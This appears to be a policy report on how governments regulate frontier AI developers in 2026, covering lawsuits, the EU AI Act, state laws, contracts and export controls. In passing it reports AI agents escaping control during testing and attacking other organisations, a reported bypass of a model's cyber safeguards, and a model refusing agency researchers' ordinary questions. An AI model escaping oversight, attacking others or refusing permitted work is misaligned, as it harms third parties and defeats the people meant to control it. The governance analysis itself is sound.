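On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, but the claims in press reports rest on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and, by the company's own count, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation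 and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The suit is good evidence that a state can take a developer to court without its consent. It is weaker evidence for AI-specific statutes, and it partly supports the White House's claim that existing law already contains penalties. If Bonta wins, he will have used a general consumer law to hold a developer liable, which no one has yet done with SB 53. He may have chosen the older laws because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly.

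### The European design

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties into the law itself. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

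Such general duties leave a company unsure what it has to do, so the EU offers a more detailed Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few with systemic-risk models. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance another way. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, as Kroet (2025) also noted when the Commission named the first 26 signatories.

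The European Commission listed 21 signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight names had gone from the list, none of them a leading developer, and one had been added. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

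A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice has to devise its own proof of compliance and persuade the regulator to accept it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The pressure to sign is real, though Meta's refusal suggests that companies can resist it. Supporters of the Act would probably say this pressure is why so many leading developers signed.

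Article 54 of the EU AI Act gives regulators a contact in the EU when a provider is based elsewhere. Before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, such a provider must appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers requests from the Commission's AI Office and cooperates with it. The AI Office can contact the representative instead of the provider. A representative that believes its client is breaking the Act must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. The requirement does not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

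An American laboratory with no European office therefore still has a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. But the representative acts for one provider and could not promise that the laboratory would delay a model unless the laboratory also gave it that power. The fines in Article 101 also fall on the provider, and could be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission has more leverage over such a company through access to the EU market, because the Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

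### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, but it must wait until 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

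On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been in which their agents attacked other organisations, and which had occurred in Europe. It considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A company can report only the incidents it knows about, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

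The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg and relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

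*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires a company's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally.

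### What the maximum penalties amount to

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A hypothetical developer had sales of $36.5 billion last financial year, an average of $100 million a day, and now sells $200 million a day. It might advertise a "run rate" of $73 billion, which is what its sales would total over a year at today's level. The European cap on fines is based on turnover in the last financial year, $36.5 billion, so the maximum fine is $1.095 billion. Using the run rate by mistake would double that figure.

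| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at last year's sales | Time to earn it at current sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| SB 53, twelve violations | $12 million | 2.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| AI Act, Article 101 | $1.095 billion | 11 days | 5.5 days |

The row with twelve violations covers a case in which a court finds that a company wrongly left out all four risk tiers for three models and counts each omission separately. Even then, the European maximum is about 90 times higher. The two laws' maximum penalties are closer for a company with $500 million in turnover. It would earn $1 million in about 17 hours, and 3% of its turnover would be $15 million, so the €15 million minimum for the European cap would probably apply.

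These are maximum penalties, which regulators seldom impose. A company deciding whether to obey SB 53 could compare the penalty with the cost of the precautions. OpenAI has said that its stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a company that cared only about the fine might prefer to pay it. California had an alternative in SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

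Court orders may deter a company more than fines do. In the OpenAI case, the state seeks civil penalties of only $2,500 per violation, though the total would depend on how the court counted violations. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

### State laws on reporting and audits

Later state laws add provisions that SB 53 lacks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly outside audits of whether a company complies. Tam notes that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

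Audits raise the question of who oversees the auditors, and California passed two laws on this in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster than planned.

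Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, in a September order that followed the agent attacks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of the ideas came from the bill he had vetoed. The resulting report, which Newsom presented on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards itself and that licensed auditors test models against them. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI and order a company to shut down a model.

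Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.

The shutdown power would apply if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

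### Slow, soon outdated and good for incumbents

Critics say that legislation takes too long. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, signed SB 53 a year later and was still collecting recommendations two years after the veto. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. The Accord's three-month deadline for hiring an auditor is short by comparison. Supporters can answer that companies caused some of the delay by lobbying against the bills, that a statute, once in force, applies to every covered company at once, and that the AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers.

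Some evidence supports the complaint that statutes become outdated. SB 53's definition of a critical incident looked inadequate seven months after the law took effect, when AI agents carried out a serious attack that injured nobody. But the rest of the act is flexible. Companies write the technical details and revise them at least once a year if necessary, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The European Code can also change without an amendment to the AI Act. The drawback of this flexibility is that a legislature leaves more to companies or regulators when it fixes less in the statute.

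Rules may also favour the companies that can most easily afford to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the additions OpenAI wanted could protect it from smaller rivals, though he thinks they could also be a necessary protection. OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules a year earlier in a letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The $500 million threshold addresses much of this concern, since a start-up below it escapes the main duties. The legislature accepted the risk of this exemption, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too and that more legislation might then be necessary.

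Other critics predicted that SB 53 would lead to more regulation. Albergotti reported that companies saw it as a slippery slope, and that OpenAI compared it to a California environmental law that began with a simple requirement and ended up obstructing construction for decades. The November recommendations suggest that the critics were right to expect more regulation. Whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are, and OpenAI has since asked for part of the change.

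### Which government may legislate

A developer may face duties from several American states as well as the EU, and much of the industry would prefer one federal law. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said California's SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions, but that its "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states, rather than Congress, to lead on AI regulation. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that Anthropic also preferred a federal law but supported SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". California's expert panel argued in June 2025 that a state could align its standards with those of others and still meet its duty to protect residents (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*).

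In 2025 some Republicans proposed that Congress ban state AI regulation for ten years, a measure Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument". Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Neither proposal became law. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so Trump used his December 2025 order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws instead.

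Other proposals combine preemption with some federal duties. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would require the largest developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, and would bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. People harmed by AI could still seek compensation in ordinary courts. Companies would have one set of rules, but the plan depends on lawsuits after the harm is done, which are little use against a catastrophe.

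Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

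Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model than California's panel recommends. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Under the California proposal, the state could suspend a model first, and the developer would have to go to court to reverse the order. Errors would therefore tend to leave dangerous models running under Anthropic's draft and shut down safe ones under California's. Anthropic has an interest in the choice, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

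Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts that statement, but the two are consistent if the draft counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the competing House bill.

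Many Democrats oppose preemption that would weaken state safeguards, and their victory in November makes Congress less likely to simply override the states. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and has promised to introduce an AI safety bill there. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state can let developers meet its reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore exempt a developer from part of the act without a vote in Congress, by agreeing to contract terms that the developer could not meet while also obeying the act.

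## The case for contracts and settlements with individual developers

A contract can also add safety duties that no statute contains. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI this way in 2025, and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes have agreements with several developers. When a developer wants something from officials, such as an approval, expert help or a sale, they can ask for safety commitments in return, without needing a majority in a legislature or a representative of the whole industry.

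An agreement with one developer can be more specific than a law. California's agreement with OpenAI names the person who was to chair the company's safety committee, which a statute for all large developers could hardly do. But an agreement isn't necessarily quicker to reach. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and finished a year later, and California took about as long to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53.

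### What makes an agreement enforceable

A contract needs identified parties, signatories with authority to bind them, and an exchange in which each side gives or gives up something in return for the other's promise. Lawyers in the US and England call this exchange consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. There must also be a remedy, usually damages (money to make up for the loss), but a court can order a party to do what it promised if money would be inadequate.

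If a developer promises a government institute "to cooperate on safety", a judge could not easily say what would break that promise. If the developer instead promises to hand over each new model 30 days before release, in return for the institute's test results, a judge need only compare the handover date with the release date. Damages would still be a poor remedy, because the institute loses no money when a model arrives late. The agreement would be worth much more if a court were willing to order the developer to delay the release.

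A settlement is a contract in which one side gives up a claim or an objection. Settlements suit governments because officials can often raise objections that a company would concede a lot to remove.

### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion.

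The two officials had a say because state attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Bonta relied on a California law that makes him responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

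Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, which was her own decision, and made OpenAI's commitments a condition of it. Bonta and OpenAI signed an agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main safety terms are these:

- On safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
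- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can order precautions, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings.
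- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

The California agreement has most of what a contract needs. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for OpenAI's promises. A deputy general counsel signed for OpenAI, and each signatory confirmed in the agreement that they had authority to bind their side. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. That last term is a considerable improvement on a pledge, which a company can drop whenever it likes, but the agreement specifies no penalty.

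If the committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors or sue under the contract that gives the committee its approval right. If the nonprofit did nothing, California's attorney general could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum, or use the office's general powers over charities. A judge would struggle to put a dollar figure on the harm to Californians, so an order to withdraw the model would make more sense than damages. Customers and rival companies probably couldn't sue, because the memorandum applies only to its two parties.

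Delaware would have to rely on Jennings's authority over nonprofits. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, has quoted that remark back at her.

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may give up. The attorney general would get advance notice of a change of control but has no veto under the memorandum, and would have to persuade a court to stop it. Almost all of the nonprofit's directors are also directors of the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the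 business.

There is now some evidence that it has. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites this testimony but still raises concerns. It found no sign in September 2026 that the committee had its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and with about a month left it had not done so.

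Outsiders also cannot check exactly what the committee may approve, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right, but the attorney general, who can enforce the promise, is entitled to a copy. Nobody has yet tested the memorandum in court, and the reported claims in Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI rest on other laws.

### Testing agreements with the American and British institutes

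The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Neither has a general power to demand access to a model, so both need the developer's agreement.

The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating them. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but it announced no right to block a release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since reached agreements with the Commerce Department too.

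The government described the 2024 agreements as memoranda of understanding but did not publish the texts with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell from it how long before release a developer had to hand over a model or how either side could leave. The title doesn't show whether the agreements are binding. California's agreement with OpenAI has the same title and includes court and termination clauses, while other memoranda of understanding only record what the parties intend to do.

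If a testing agreement only records intentions, either side can stop cooperating at any time. If it is a contract with no fixed term, courts often let either side end it after reasonable notice. A developer would have to stay in the agreement only if it had accepted a fixed period or given up its right to withdraw, as OpenAI did in California.

Developers still have reasons to stay in these agreements. They get their models tested by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company would struggle to learn elsewhere. A company that left shortly before releasing a powerful model would also attract suspicion. Much the same incentives support a pledge, but the agreements have a practical advantage because an institute knows at once when a developer has not delivered a model.

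### Anthropic's attempt to bind the Defense Department

Governments also buy AI, and a department can make testing or incident reporting a condition of the purchase. Developers can seek conditions too. In the most prominent fight over purchase terms in 2026, Anthropic tried to keep limits on how the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use its models.

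Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

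These limits bound the department only by contract. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It also could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it would have had trouble discovering a breach. Governments have the same difficulty with developers' promises about what happens inside a laboratory.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered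 the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The department held that the law, not a supplier, should limit the armed forces. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would have reason to object to that. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The department could have avoided this uncertainty by buying another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

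On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the two threats were contradictory, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

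Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. The following day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

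### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court that month. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings came a month apart and reached opposite conclusions.

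| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
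| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two judges to one |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make every defence contractor cut its ties with the company. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. But her order does not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and the department can still end its contracts lawfully.

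The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague, asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and thought it was. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. In the record before her, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the department that he had no objection to the operation.

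Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like the other statute, requires malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that under the majority's reading the government might treat a logistics firm as a supply-chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

The courts' disagreement about motive matters to any developer that negotiates with a government. A company that quietly refuses a term may have little to fear beyond losing the sale if Lin is right that the department punished criticism, but not if the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal alone was enough to prompt the department's action. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk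 Ban*).

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader ban, but the FASCSA designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). Defence contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured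 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The limits of bargaining with one company at a time

A government can put a developer under far more pressure when it can also tell its contractors what to buy. The department's own agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors and other customers connected to the department would leave too.

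It could use the same method for safety. A department could require its contractors to use only models that a government institute has tested, and to pass the requirement on to their subcontractors. Developers that had never dealt with the government would then have a reason to submit their models for testing. The contract would still bind only the firms that signed it, whereas an open-source licence is meant to bind everyone who copies the work. A developer could also decline to submit its models and do without those customers.

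The deal with OpenAI would be even harder to repeat. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed them not to object. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not start as charities, so charity law gives officials no similar leverage over them. OpenAI's promises do not oblige competitors to hold back dangerous models, and if its committee halted a release, OpenAI alone would bear the commercial cost.

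Competition also weakens a developer that wants to impose terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day the department broke with Anthropic. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract.

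A developer that wants no approval, test results or sales from a government has no reason to sign an agreement with it. Many people who modify open-weight models are in this position, as are foreign laboratories that sell mainly at home. A leading American company could also be in this position if it decided that federal work wasn't worth the trouble. Hegseth tried to address that possibility by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, because an order under the act would not have required Anthropic's consent.

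## The case for orders under powers the executive already holds

Congress has already passed laws that let officials give a company orders and penalise it for disobeying. In June 2026 the Trump administration used one of these laws against Anthropic, which withdrew two models worldwide within hours. People who favour this approach argue that national security can't wait for a developer's consent or a new act of Congress, and that the existing powers are enough. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, described its mission in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) as safeguarding the country's critical technology and supply chains. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal case, which is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and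 that they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a draft order in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. Trump later signed a nearly identical order. The draft gave the government 90 days of early access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), but Trump settled on 30.

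The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses models' hacking ability more than any other danger. Agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

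A developer that declines breaks no rule. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. But this clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, and another clause preserves every power they already have by law. A third clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A company that took the order as a promise of voluntary treatment therefore had no protection from an agency with a statute of its own, and the Commerce Department used such a statute ten days later.

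### From the letter to the withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

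Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei wanted more time and information and made no commitment, according to a summary of press reports in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a "bad decision".

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to send either model to any destination or give any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

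Americans could still lawfully use both models. But the requirement took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Two weeks of talks followed. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which reduced friction, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted,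 and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

The order changed Anthropic's behavior. During the talks, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. How much safer this made anyone is less clear. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models already on the market could do everything in Amazon's report. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than the old one did. But the order was fast, whereas Jennings had needed a year to finish her review of OpenAI's restructuring.

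### What an "is informed" letter is

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS notifies a company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without a public draft or comment period, and BIS doesn't publish the letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issues a public rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

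The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.** This provision tells the Commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".
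- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations.** This provision lets BIS require a licence for any item that the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will use it. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

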